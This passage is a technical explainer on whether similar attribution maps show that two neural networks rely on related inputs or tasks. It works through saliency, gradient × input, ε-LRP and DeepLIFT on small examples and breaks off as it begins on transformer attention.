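# Using Attribution Maps to Judge Whether Two Networks Rely on Related Inputs

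## What comparing two networks' attribution maps is meant to show

An attribution map scores each feature of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, by how much it contributed to a neural network's output or could change it. Researchers developed these maps to explain single decisions of single networks. In 2019, Song, Chen and colleagues used them to compare networks in *Deep Model Transferability from Attribution Maps*. They computed the maps of many networks on the same photographs, measured how similar the maps were, and treated close similarity as a sign that two networks perform related tasks. The method needs no labels or further training. Whether it is sound depends on what "related" means and on several assumptions needed to get from similar maps to that conclusion.

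### Networks, gradients and maps

A neural network is a function: numbers go in and numbers come out. An image classifier takes the brightness values of the pixels and returns one score for each class it knows, such as "horse" or "car". It does this in layers. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write the whole network as a composition,

$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)},$$

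where the first layer $f^{(1)}$ acts on the input and each later layer acts on the numbers that the previous one produced. The units that hold these in-between numbers are hidden units, and the numbers themselves are their activations. Together, the activations of one layer are the network's representation of the input at that layer.

If raising one pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the network's score for "horse" by 0.002, the gradient of that score with respect to the pixel is about 0.2. A single backward pass through the network computes this gradient for every pixel. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to this one photograph and can be badly wrong about large ones, such as blacking the pixel out. The simplest attribution map, saliency, is the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel. Other methods (gradient × input, DeepLIFT, ε-LRP) divide the score itself, or a change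 in it, among the pixels.

The target output is the number whose attribution one computes. It can be a class score, the activation of one hidden unit, or a summary of a hidden layer. Networks built for different tasks often have no output in common. For example, one might return a distance for every pixel and another a thousand class scores. Song and colleagues therefore computed a map for each unit of a hidden layer and averaged those maps. They used about 1,000 unlabelled images as the probe set, the shared collection of inputs.

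*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) describes attribution, in its taxonomy of explanations, as assigning credit or blame to input features. The survey cautions that a saliency map is only a mask over the input, and that the viewer supplies the explanation that the network decided as it did because of a particular part. Comparing two maps raises this problem for each of them.

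### Two classifiers and one horse

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compares two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs in twenty classes. One is a deep neural network. The other is a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that collects statistics about small patches of the image and feeds them to a linear classifier. The Fisher model is not a neural network, but the paper adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, the family to which ε-LRP belongs) to produce maps for both models. On the class "horse", the two performed almost equally well, with an average precision of 81.60% for the deep network and 80.45% for the Fisher model.

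The deep network's and the Fisher model's attribution maps of the same horse photograph had almost nothing in common. The deep network's map highlighted the horse, while the Fisher model's map was almost entirely on a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection carried such a tag.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, checked the finding by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened the Fisher model's decision but barely changed the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher model's classification from "car" to "horse".

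The attribution maps correctly indicated that the two networks relied on different inputs, and cutting out the tag was enough to confirm this. Showing that two networks rely on the same inputs is harder, because it requires ruling out any similar feature that only one of them uses, and even a thousand photographs cannot guarantee that there is none.

### Three meanings of "related"

Two networks have the *same function* if they give the same output for every input. They have *shared reliance* if changing the same input features changes both networks' outputs. Two tasks are *related* if features learned for one help in learning the other.

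Two networks that compute the same function rely on the same inputs. If $f(x) = g(x)$ for every input, then for any edited input $x'$ we have $f(x') - f(x) = g(x') - g(x)$, so each edit changes both outputs by the same amount. "Every input" includes edited images, such as horses with the tag cut out and cars with the tag pasted in. Agreement on a dataset is much weaker, because models that agree there can still differ on other inputs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets between models that predicted the same labels, using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the two models' feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The disagreement was worst between different kinds of model, such as decision trees and linear models.

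None of the other implications holds in practice. Small examples are enough to break them:

- **Shared reliance without the same function.** One network returns $x_1 + x_2$ and another $x_1 - x_2$. Changing either feature changes both outputs, yet the outputs differ.
- **Shared reliance without task relatedness.** One network counts how many of 100 black-and-white pixels are white, and another computes a scrambled code (a hash) of the same pixels. Flipping any pixel almost always changes both, but nothing computed on the way to the hash need make counting easier.
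- **Task relatedness without shared reliance.** One network reads a digit in the left half of an image and another reads a digit in the right half. Detectors for pen strokes learned on the left are useful on the right. Erasing the left half still does nothing to the second network.

In the remaining case, two networks compute the same function but their features are not equally reusable. This case is odder, because networks with the same function are by definition doing the same task. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so one picture shows everything a network does. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and draws a skull. The team trained a second network by ordinary gradient descent to draw the same skull. The pictures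 match, but the hidden units look nothing alike. Varying individual weights was a far better way to vary the picture's underlying concepts in the evolved network than in the trained one. Kumar and colleagues argue that the disorder inside the trained network would also hamper later learning, but this is a hypothesis that the skull comparison does not test.

### The inference as a chain

Song and colleagues' intuition is that models that focus on similar regions should produce correlated representations, and so may transfer well to each other. Starting from the attribution maps, the reasoning has four steps.

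1. The two networks' maps are similar.
2. Therefore both networks attend to the same regions, in the sense that their target outputs depend on them.
3. Therefore their internal representations are correlated.
4. Therefore they do related work.

Moving from step 1 to step 2 assumes that the maps are accurate. Pairs of networks that compute the same function but have different maps cast doubt on this assumption, as do pairs that compute different functions but have matching maps. Editing the input, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag, tests step 2 directly and can show that a conclusion drawn from the maps is wrong.

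Moving from 2 to 3 means assuming that two networks that use the same region extract the same information from it. The sheep photographs of Bach and colleagues are a counterexample. Both classifiers concentrated relevance on the animal, with little on its surroundings. But the Fisher model used the texture of the wool, while the deep network used the outline of the body, and average precision for this class was 49.58% for the Fisher model and 74.04% for the deep network. In a coarse enough comparison of regions, the two classifiers would look alike.

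Song and colleagues compared the similarity of the maps with the results of SVCCA, which measures how well linear combinations of one layer's activations can match those of another. This tests whether networks with similar maps also have similar representations, but not whether they rely on similar regions of the input. The two measures could agree even if the maps were poor guides to the regions the networks use, for instance because a shared architecture shapes both the maps and the representations.

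*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives a theoretical result that bears on the move from 3 to 4. It studies networks with two linear layers, $\hat{y} = W_2 W_1 x$, whose hidden representation is $W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ changes the representation but not the function, because the two changes cancel in the output. This leaves enough freedom that Braun, Grant and Saxe could arrange the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without any loss on the task. Conversely, keeping $W_1$ and changing $W_2$ can give networks that have identical representations but compute different functions.

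Suppose two networks have identical hidden layers, in which one unit detects horses and another detects copyright tags. The first network computes its "horse" score from the horse unit, and the second computes it from the tag unit. Attribution maps of the class score would show this difference, but maps averaged over the hidden layer would be identical. The choice of target output can therefore determine whether the networks appear to rely on related inputs.

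Braun and colleagues also prove that networks which are robust to noise in their weights have much less of this freedom, and must use representations that reflect the task. Their simulations suggest that the same pattern holds in nonlinear networks. But a given trained network may not be that robust, and Klabunde and colleagues conclude that one cannot in general expect networks with similar outputs to have similar representations, or the reverse.

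Transfer experiments test the whole chain at once by checking whether the candidate networks ranked highest by their maps transfer best. A ranking that predicts transfer well is useful even to someone who doubts steps 2 and 3, but it is weak evidence for those steps. Comparing networks trained the same way from different random starts doesn't test any link in the chain, but it provides a ceiling for the similarity scores. A similarity of 0.6 can't be interpreted without that ceiling and a floor from networks known to be unrelated.

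### Where the assumption came from

Song and colleagues credit the idea to *Paying More Attention to Attention* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016), which trained a small "student" network to copy the attention maps of a larger, already trained "teacher". These maps show which parts of an image the network relies on. The student learned from labels as usual, with an added penalty for differences between its maps and the teacher's. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, one student's error fell from 8.77% to 7.93%. On the much larger ImageNet, another student's error fell from 30.4% to 29.3%.

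Those students copied activation maps, which add up the squared activations of a layer at each position in the image. Such a map shows where the layer is active, whether or not the output depends on that activity, so it is not an attribution map. Zagoruyko and Komodakis also tried a version with gradients, which is closer to saliency. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(W_S, x) + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert J_S - J_T \rVert_2,$$

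where $\mathcal{L}$ is the student's ordinary training loss, $W_S$ its weights, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, and $J_S$ and $J_T$ the gradients of the student's and the teacher's loss with respect to the input pixels. They tested this only on CIFAR-10, with a small network and one run per method.

| Added to the student's training | Uses a teacher? | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 13.5 |
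| Penalty on the size of the gradient | No | 12.5 |
| Copying the teacher's gradient map | Yes | 12.1 |
| Copying the teacher's outputs (knowledge distillation) | Yes | 12.1 |
| Penalty if the gradient map fails to mirror when the image is mirrored | No | 11.8 |
| Copying the teacher's activation maps | Yes | 11.2 |

Copying the teacher's gradient map reduced error by 1.4 points. Keeping the gradient small without a teacher reduced it by 1.0, and the mirror penalty reduced it by 1.7. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a few tenths may be noise. Still, the table gives little reason to think that the gain came from the content of the teacher's map, since any penalty that constrains the gradient seems to help.

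Even if the gain were entirely due to copying, it would not support the inference that Song and colleagues need. The student experiments show that forcing two maps to match improves a student. The comparison method is used to infer that two networks are related when their maps are alike without being forced to match. But two networks may have similar maps without being related, even if copying a good network's map helps a student learn.

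The experiments also included no unrelated pairs. Song and colleagues note that in this line of work the teacher and the student always have the same task. Inferring relatedness from maps requires knowing that unrelated networks produce dissimilar maps, and same-task pairs cannot show that. Zagoruyko and Komodakis did not run the natural control, which would have been to have a student copy the maps of a network trained for a different task.

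It is also easy to draw the wrong conclusion from the assumption as people usually state it. Klabunde and colleagues describe gradient-based measures as resting on the premise that similar models have similar gradients, and Song and colleagues likewise assume that related models should produce similar maps. Even if this is true, it only allows one to conclude that two networks are unrelated when their maps differ. People want to conclude that two networks are related because their maps are similar, which doesn't follow.

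### What people want from the comparison

Attribution maps were first compared to choose a network to transfer from. A developer with few labelled examples would rather start from a network trained for a related task than from nothing, and has to pick one. Taskonomy, a 2018 project by Amir Zamir and colleagues, trained a network for each of 26 vision tasks, then trained the transfers between them and scored the results. The number of transfers grows with the square of the number of tasks, and the project took thousands of GPU hours. Dwivedi and Roig (2019), in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, compared the networks' internal features instead, which the survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes as orders of magnitude faster. Song and colleagues replaced the features with attribution maps. Because this use is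 about task relatedness, every step in the inference from similar maps to related tasks must hold, or the method must at least have a good record of predictions.

In model fingerprinting, the owner of a model tries to find out whether a competitor's product is the same model under a new name. An untouched copy has the same weights and therefore the same maps, so clearly different maps rule one out. Similar maps are weaker evidence of copying, because two teams that independently train on the same public data may also end up with similar maps. The owner wants to know whether the two models have a common origin, which none of the three meanings of "related" quite covers.

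An auditor needs the least from the comparison. When a bank or a hospital replaces one model with another of equal accuracy, the auditor wants to know whether the new one uses the same evidence. Thackshanaramana observes that auditing practice tends to assume it does once the predictions match. Anyone who had made that assumption and replaced the deep network with the Fisher model, because their average precision differed by only one point, would have ended up with a model that detected copyright tags. Since the auditor is asking only about shared reliance, only the first link of the chain matters, and the auditor can test it by changing the inputs.

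## Computing the maps: saliency, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and ε-LRP

Inferring shared reliance from similar maps is only as reliable as the maps themselves. Song and colleagues computed theirs with saliency, gradient × input and ε-LRP. Later comparisons also include DeepLIFT. Each method runs the network forwards once to record every activation, then works backwards from the target output to the pixels. The methods differ in what they pass back through each unit, so the same score means something different in each.

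### A network small enough to work by hand

A typical unit $j$ takes a weighted sum of the activations $a_i$ below it, adds a constant (the bias $b_j$) and applies a nonlinear function $\varphi$:

$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, a_i + b_j, \qquad a_j = \varphi(z_j).$$

In image networks $\varphi$ is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. A unit is called active when its $z$ is positive.

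Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare attribution methods on a network with two inputs and three ReLUs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

At the input $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$, the first two ReLUs return $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$. The last unit has weights 1 and −1 and a bias of −1, so its sum is $z = 3 - 1 - 1 = 1$ and the output is 1. At the all-zero baseline, the first two ReLUs return 0, the last sum is $\bar z = -1$, and the output is 0. (A bar marks a value at the baseline.)

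This network is small enough that we can measure the effect of each input by removing them one at a time. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it from 1 to 2. The effects are therefore 1 and −1, and none of the four methods returns this pair of numbers.

### Saliency

The saliency of input $i$ for a target output $S$ is

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

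The backward pass is ordinary backpropagation. It starts with the derivative of $S$ with respect to itself, which is 1, and applies the chain rule one layer at a time:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_i} = \sum_j w_{ji}\, \varphi'(z_j)\, \frac{\partial S}{\partial a_j}.$$

For a ReLU, $\varphi'(z_j)$ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if its sum is negative, so an inactive unit blocks everything that would pass through it. On $f$ the steps are:

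1. The last unit is active ($z = 1$), so a derivative of 1 passes through it.
2. Its weights turn this into 1 for $a_1$ and −1 for $a_2$.
3. Both of the first ReLUs are active, so the gradient with respect to the inputs is $(1, -1)$.
4. Taking absolute values gives a saliency map of $(1, 1)$.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justify saliency maps by starting from a linear model, $S = w^T x + b$, in which the size of each weight is a natural measure of its pixel's importance. A deep network isn't linear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. For colour images, they took each pixel's largest absolute gradient across the three colour channels. They used class scores rather than the probabilities computed from them, since a class's probability can rise just because the other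 classes' scores fall.

On this reading, a saliency map shows which pixels need the least change to affect the score most. Simonyan and colleagues expected those pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects. Even with five guesses per image, the boxes were wrong for 46.4% of test images, against 29.9% for the winner of that year's challenge, which was trained on object locations. Saliency maps therefore contain information about where objects are, even though the network was trained only on class labels.

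The scores do not sum to anything meaningful. The absolute value also hides the direction of an effect. For example, raising $x_2$ lowers the output of $f$, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ get the same score.

### Gradient × input

This method keeps the sign and multiplies by the value of the input:

$$R_i = x_i\, \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient × input uses the same backward pass as saliency, then multiplies the gradient elementwise by the input. For $f$, the gradient is $(1, -1)$ and the input is $(3, 1)$, so the map is $(3, -1)$.

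*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient × input as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The approximation is poor here. The scores sum to 2, but setting both inputs to zero lowers the output by only 1, and $x_1$ alone gets a score three times the whole output. The gradient is accurate for the first unit of change in $x_1$, since lowering $x_1$ from 3 to 2 takes the output from 1 to 0. Lowering it further has no effect because the last ReLU is already at zero, but multiplying the gradient by 3 counts those two units as well.

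A ReLU network is linear around a given input, so its output equals the sum of the gradient × input scores plus the biases' contribution. In $f$, the scores sum to 2 and the bias contributes −1, so the output is 1.

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a financial example to separate the two kinds of map. Suppose two investments grow into a capital of $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, and someone has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. The gradient is $(1.05, 10)$, so the second investment is the better place for the next dollar. Gradient × input is $(105{,}000,\ 10{,}000)$, so the first investment accounts for most of the capital. Both maps are correct, but they describe different things. Ancona and colleagues call maps like the gradient local, because they describe tiny changes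 around the input, and maps like gradient × input global, because they describe contributions relative to a baseline.

When two networks' maps for the same photograph are multiplied by the input, they share the photograph as a factor, so both maps are zero wherever the input is zero, whatever the networks do. Ancona and colleagues note that multiplication often makes maps sharper, but that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the image itself.

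The meaning of "zero" also depends on how the images are preprocessed for each network. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image, so an input of zero is that average. Ancona and colleagues scaled handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the pen strokes were 1, which makes zero a mid-grey. Gradient × input maps for two networks with different preprocessing therefore use different baseline images.

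Song and colleagues' averaging over hidden units also affects saliency and gradient × input differently. The average of the units' gradients equals the gradient of their average activation, so one backward pass gives the averaged gradient × input map. This doesn't work for saliency, which takes absolute values. If one unit has a gradient of 1 at some pixel and another has −1, their average saliency there is 1, but the saliency of their average activation is 0. Song and colleagues' formula averages the units' saliencies, but they also state that a single forward and backward pass is enough for every method, and one such pass can give only the saliency of the average activation.

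### ε-LRP

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, started from a bookkeeping requirement instead of a derivative. The output score is a quantity of "relevance", and each layer should hand all of it down to the layer below. Many rules satisfy this. The epsilon rule gives each lower unit a share in proportion to what it contributed to the sum above:

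$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\, w_{ji}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ stops the fraction from exploding when $z_j$ is close to zero. The rule contains no derivative of $\varphi$: relevance that reaches a unit's activation $a_j$ goes straight to the terms of its sum $z_j$. With $\varepsilon$ close to zero, the steps on $f$ are:

1. The output starts with a relevance equal to its value, 1.
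2. The last unit's sum is 1, made up of 3 from $a_1$, −1 from $a_2$ and −1 from the bias. Their shares are 3/1, −1/1 and −1/1.
3. So $a_1$ receives 3, $a_2$ receives −1, and the bias keeps −1.
4. Each of the first ReLUs has a single input and no bias, so its relevance passes down whole. The map is $(3, -1)$.

Relevance that goes to a bias never reaches the pixels. Bach and colleagues calculate how much the units below $j$ receive in total, with $\varepsilon = 0$:

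$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right).$$

In $f$ this is $1 \times (1 + 1) = 2$. The bias absorbs a negative amount of relevance, so the total relevance assigned to the inputs exceeds the output. An ε-LRP map therefore sums to the output only if the biases absorb no net relevance and $\varepsilon$ is negligible.

Details that papers often leave out can change the map, such as whether $z_j$ in the denominator includes the bias. The rule in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes only the inputs' contributions. In $f$ the denominator then becomes $3 - 1 = 2$, and the map is $(1.5, -0.5)$. The size of $\varepsilon$ also matters, because $\varepsilon$ absorbs relevance too. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.01$ barely changes the map, giving $(2.96, -0.98)$, but $\varepsilon = 1$ gives $(1.125, -0.25)$, which shrinks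 the second score proportionally more than the first.

The name "LRP" also covers other rules. The αβ rule of Bach and colleagues divides relevance separately among positive and negative contributions. In the version that keeps only the positive ones, $x_1$ receives all the relevance and the map of $f$ is $(1, 0)$. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses the ε rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the final classification layer and the αβ rule in the convolutional layers. Results for ε-LRP with a tiny $\varepsilon$ may not apply to LRP maps made this way.

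People read an ε-LRP map as a division of the score: positive pixels are evidence for the class, negative pixels evidence against it.

### DeepLIFT

Gradients can miss an input's contribution even without noise or bad training. In another example from Sundararajan and colleagues, $h(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so saliency and gradient × input both attribute none of the rise to $x$. They count LRP among the methods that avoid this problem, but the epsilon rule, with the bias in the denominator, does not. At $x = 2$ the inner ReLU returns 0, so the whole output comes from the constant 1, which receives all the relevance.

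Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, deal with this by explaining a difference. They choose a baseline input $\bar x$, run it through the network, and record what every unit does. Writing $\Delta$ for the value on the real input minus the value on the baseline, they require the contributions $C_i$ to satisfy

$$\sum_i C_i = \Delta S = S(x) - S(\bar x).$$

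To get there they define a multiplier for each connection: the contribution divided by the difference in the input. Multipliers chain together as derivatives do, so a single backward pass is enough. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight, and the bias drops out because it is the same on both inputs. For a nonlinearity, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the ratio of the differences,

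$$m = \frac{\Delta a_j}{\Delta z_j} = \frac{\varphi(z_j) - \varphi(\bar z_j)}{z_j - \bar z_j},$$

with the ordinary derivative standing in when $\Delta z_j$ is close to zero. On $f$, with the all-zero baseline:

1. The last unit's sum rises from −1 to 1, a difference of 2, while its output rises from 0 to 1. Its multiplier is 1/2.
2. The weights turn this into 1/2 for $a_1$ and −1/2 for $a_2$.
3. The first ReLUs go from 0 to 3 and from 0 to 1, exactly as their inputs do, so their multipliers are 1.
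4. Multiplying by the input differences gives $3 \times \tfrac12 = 1.5$ and $1 \times (-\tfrac12) = -0.5$.

The scores sum to 1, the change in the output. On $h$, the sum entering the inner ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is again 1/2. The score for $x$ is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the whole rise in the output.

DeepLIFT also changes less abruptly near thresholds. For a single unit $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$, every method gives $x$ a score of 0 at $x = 9.9$. At $x = 10.1$, where the output is 0.1, DeepLIFT gives $x$ a score of 0.1, while gradient × input gives it 10.1 and the bias accounts for the remaining −10.

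DeepLIFT requires a choice of baseline, and that choice can reverse the result. With the baseline $(3, 0)$ instead of $(0, 0)$, $f$ is 2 at the baseline and 1 at the input. The two points differ only in $x_2$, so the map is $(0, -1)$, and $x_1$, which had the largest score, now has a score of zero. Both maps are correct, but they describe different comparisons. Shrikumar and colleagues used all zeros for handwritten digits, where zero was the background. For DNA sequences, they used the background frequencies of the four letters or averaged over shuffled copies of the sequence. Photographs have no such obvious blank value, and using zero for them is a convention.

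The Rescale rule has a known weakness with units that combine inputs. With a baseline of zero, it attributes all of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ to the smaller input, although the result depends on both. Shrikumar and colleagues designed a second rule to correct this, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. In comparisons of attribution methods, "DeepLIFT" usually means the Rescale rule.

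### Why the methods are close relatives

ε-LRP and DeepLIFT look like alternatives to the gradient. Ancona and colleagues proved that both are backpropagation with one substitution: wherever the chain rule has the derivative $\varphi'(z_j)$, they put a different factor $g_j$. Write $D_i$ for the modified derivative of the output with respect to unit $i$, so that

$$D_i = \sum_j w_{ji}\, g_j\, D_j.$$

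For ε-LRP the claim is that every unit's relevance is $R_i = a_i D_i$, with $g_j = \varphi(z_j)/z_j$. At the output this is true by definition, because the relevance there equals the activation and $D = 1$. Suppose it is true for the units of one layer, so that $R_j = a_j D_j$. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the epsilon rule gives the layer below

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ji}}{z_j}\, a_j D_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ji}\, \frac{\varphi(z_j)}{z_j}\, D_j = a_i D_i,$$

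and the claim carries down to the pixels. For DeepLIFT the argument is shorter, because its multipliers already follow the chain rule and the Rescale ratio is the factor $g_j$. The methods then fit in one table:

| Method | Factor at each nonlinearity | Last step | Map of $f$ at (3, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | $\varphi'(z)$ | Absolute value | (1, 1) | No meaning |
| Gradient × input | $\varphi'(z)$ | Multiply by $x$ | (3, −1) | 2 |
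| ε-LRP | $\varphi(z)/z$ | Multiply by $x$ | (3, −1) | 2 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | $\dfrac{\varphi(z) - \varphi(\bar z)}{z - \bar z}$ | Multiply by $x - \bar x$ | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |

For a ReLU, $\varphi(z)/z$ is $z/z = 1$ when $z$ is positive and $0/z = 0$ when $z$ is negative, which matches the derivative. So in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP with $\varepsilon$ near zero and the bias in the denominator gives the same value as gradient × input at every pixel. Shrikumar and colleagues had already shown this in their 2016 preprint.

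DeepLIFT matches the other two methods under stricter conditions. If the baseline is all zeros, the network has no biases and $\varphi(0) = 0$, then every $\bar z$ and $\varphi(\bar z)$ is zero, and the DeepLIFT factor becomes $\varphi(z)/z$, the same as in ε-LRP. If the nonlinearities are also ReLUs, all three methods coincide. For example, if we drop the −1 from $f$, the last sum and the output both go from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the input, so the multiplier is 1 and DeepLIFT also returns $(3, -1)$.

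Real networks have biases, but DeepLIFT's factors differ from the derivatives only at ReLUs that switch between the baseline and the input. A ReLU that is active on both has a factor of 1, and one that is inactive on both has a factor of 0, the same as their derivatives. A ReLU that switches has a factor strictly between 0 and 1. In $f$ the last unit switches, and its factor of 1/2 accounts for the entire difference between $(3, -1)$ and $(1.5, -0.5)$.

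With other nonlinearities, the methods give different maps. The function tanh flattens out for large inputs. At $z = 2$ its derivative is 0.07 while $\varphi(z)/z$ is 0.48, so ε-LRP multiplies by a factor almost seven times as large as gradient × input does. The gap is even larger near zero for the sigmoid, because the sigmoid equals 0.5 there. At $z = 0.01$ its derivative is about 0.25, but $\varphi(z)/z$ is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to give meaningful maps on sigmoid networks, with the scores concentrated on a few pixels.

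### What agreement between methods is worth

Getting similar results from several attribution methods adds little support for a measured similarity between two networks, because the methods are closely related. For ReLU networks, gradient × input and ε-LRP produce the same maps, so their agreement adds no evidence. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline adds a little, since it differs at the units that switch. But it uses the same weights and multiplies by the same image, so an error from either would affect all three methods. Ancona and colleagues also proved that all the global methods they studied are identical on a linear model, and found that they were identical in practice on a shallow network that classified film reviews. Agreement in these cases shows that the network is linear or nearly so, but doesn't show which inputs it relies on.

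Disagreement between methods can be equally uninformative. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that much of it comes from methods measuring different things. They trained a ReLU network on simulated data with a known formula,

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise},$$

where $X_2$ averages 2. The plain gradient gave $X_2$ a score near 1 for every case, which is its slope. Gradient × input gave it the value of $X_2$ itself, averaging about 2. Integrated gradients, with the average input as its baseline, gave it scores centred near zero. Someone ranking features by these scores would get three different rankings from one well-fitted model, and no method would have made a mistake.

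A method that changes the inputs and reruns the network is a better check because it doesn't use the backward pass. On $f$ it gives $(1, -1)$, which shows that the score of 3 given by both gradient × input and ε-LRP is misleading.

### A mislabelled method

One label in the comparison studies is probably wrong. Song and colleagues' 2019 paper gives the formula for one of its three methods as $x_i \cdot \partial r/\partial x_i$, where $r$ is a hidden unit. The paper correctly calls this gradient × input, since the formula contains no baseline and no ratio of differences. It cites the 2016 preprint *Not Just A Black Box* as the source.

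That preprint introduced DeepLIFT and compared it with gradient × input, the method it was meant to improve on, so a citation to the preprint can refer to either. *ModelGiF* (2023), a later paper from the same group, lists the variants of the 2019 method as saliency, "DeepLIFT" and ε-LRP, and cites the same preprint for "DeepLIFT".

*ModelGiF* reports how well each variant's similarity scores match the measured transfer between tasks, with rank correlations of 0.685 for "DeepLIFT", 0.682 for ε-LRP and 0.619 for saliency. The first two are almost equal, as expected if "DeepLIFT" here were gradient × input. The networks use a modified ResNet-50, which is built on ReLUs, so gradient × input and ε-LRP should produce nearly identical maps. The near-tie isn't proof, because real DeepLIFT might have come close as well. But the 2019 formula is explicit, so it is safest to read the 0.685 as a result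 for gradient × input and not as evidence about how DeepLIFT would do.

### Four other methods

**Integrated gradients**, from Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar x + \alpha(x - \bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The integrated gradients scores sum to $S(x) - S(\bar x)$, and in practice 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral well. Because the method uses only true gradients, any two networks that compute the same function get the same map. DeepLIFT does not guarantee this, since $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2))$ computes the same function as $f$ but gets a different DeepLIFT map. On $f$, the gradient is zero for the first half of the line from $\bar x$ to $x$ and $(1, -1)$ for the second, so integrated gradients gives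 $(1.5, -0.5)$.

**Grad-CAM** uses the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small images called feature maps. It weights each feature map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, sums the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero. It produces a coarse map of regions and applies only to convolutional networks.

**LIME** treats the network as a black box. It runs the network on many altered versions of one input, for example with patches of the photograph hidden, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the network's outputs. The simple model's weights are the scores.

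**SHAP** uses the Shapley value from game theory. It switches the features from baseline to actual value one at a time, records how much each switch changes the output, and averages over every possible order. An image has far too many orders to try, so practical versions approximate the average. DeepSHAP does this by combining DeepLIFT-style propagation with several baselines. For $f$, the average can be computed exactly. Switching $x_1$ changes the output by 2 if it goes first and by 1 if it goes second, so its attribution is 1.5. Switching $x_2$ changes the output by 0 if it goes first and by $-1$ if it goes second, so its attribution is $-0.5$.

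DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and SHAP thus all give $(1.5, -0.5)$ on $f$, but they differ on $\min(x_1, x_2)$. At $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, while Shapley values attribute half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of these to the other "seems somewhat subjective".

### Adapting the rules to transformers

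The comparison studies began with convolutional networks, whose computations are mostly weighted sums and ReLUs. Transformers, the architecture used in current language models and many vision models, contain two operations that the rules above don't cover.

The first is attention, which lets each token (a piece of a word, or a patch of an image) draw information from the others. The network computes three vectors for every token, a query, a key and a value, and collects them in the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$. Then

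$$Z = \frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A = \text{softmax}(Z), \qquad O = AV,$$

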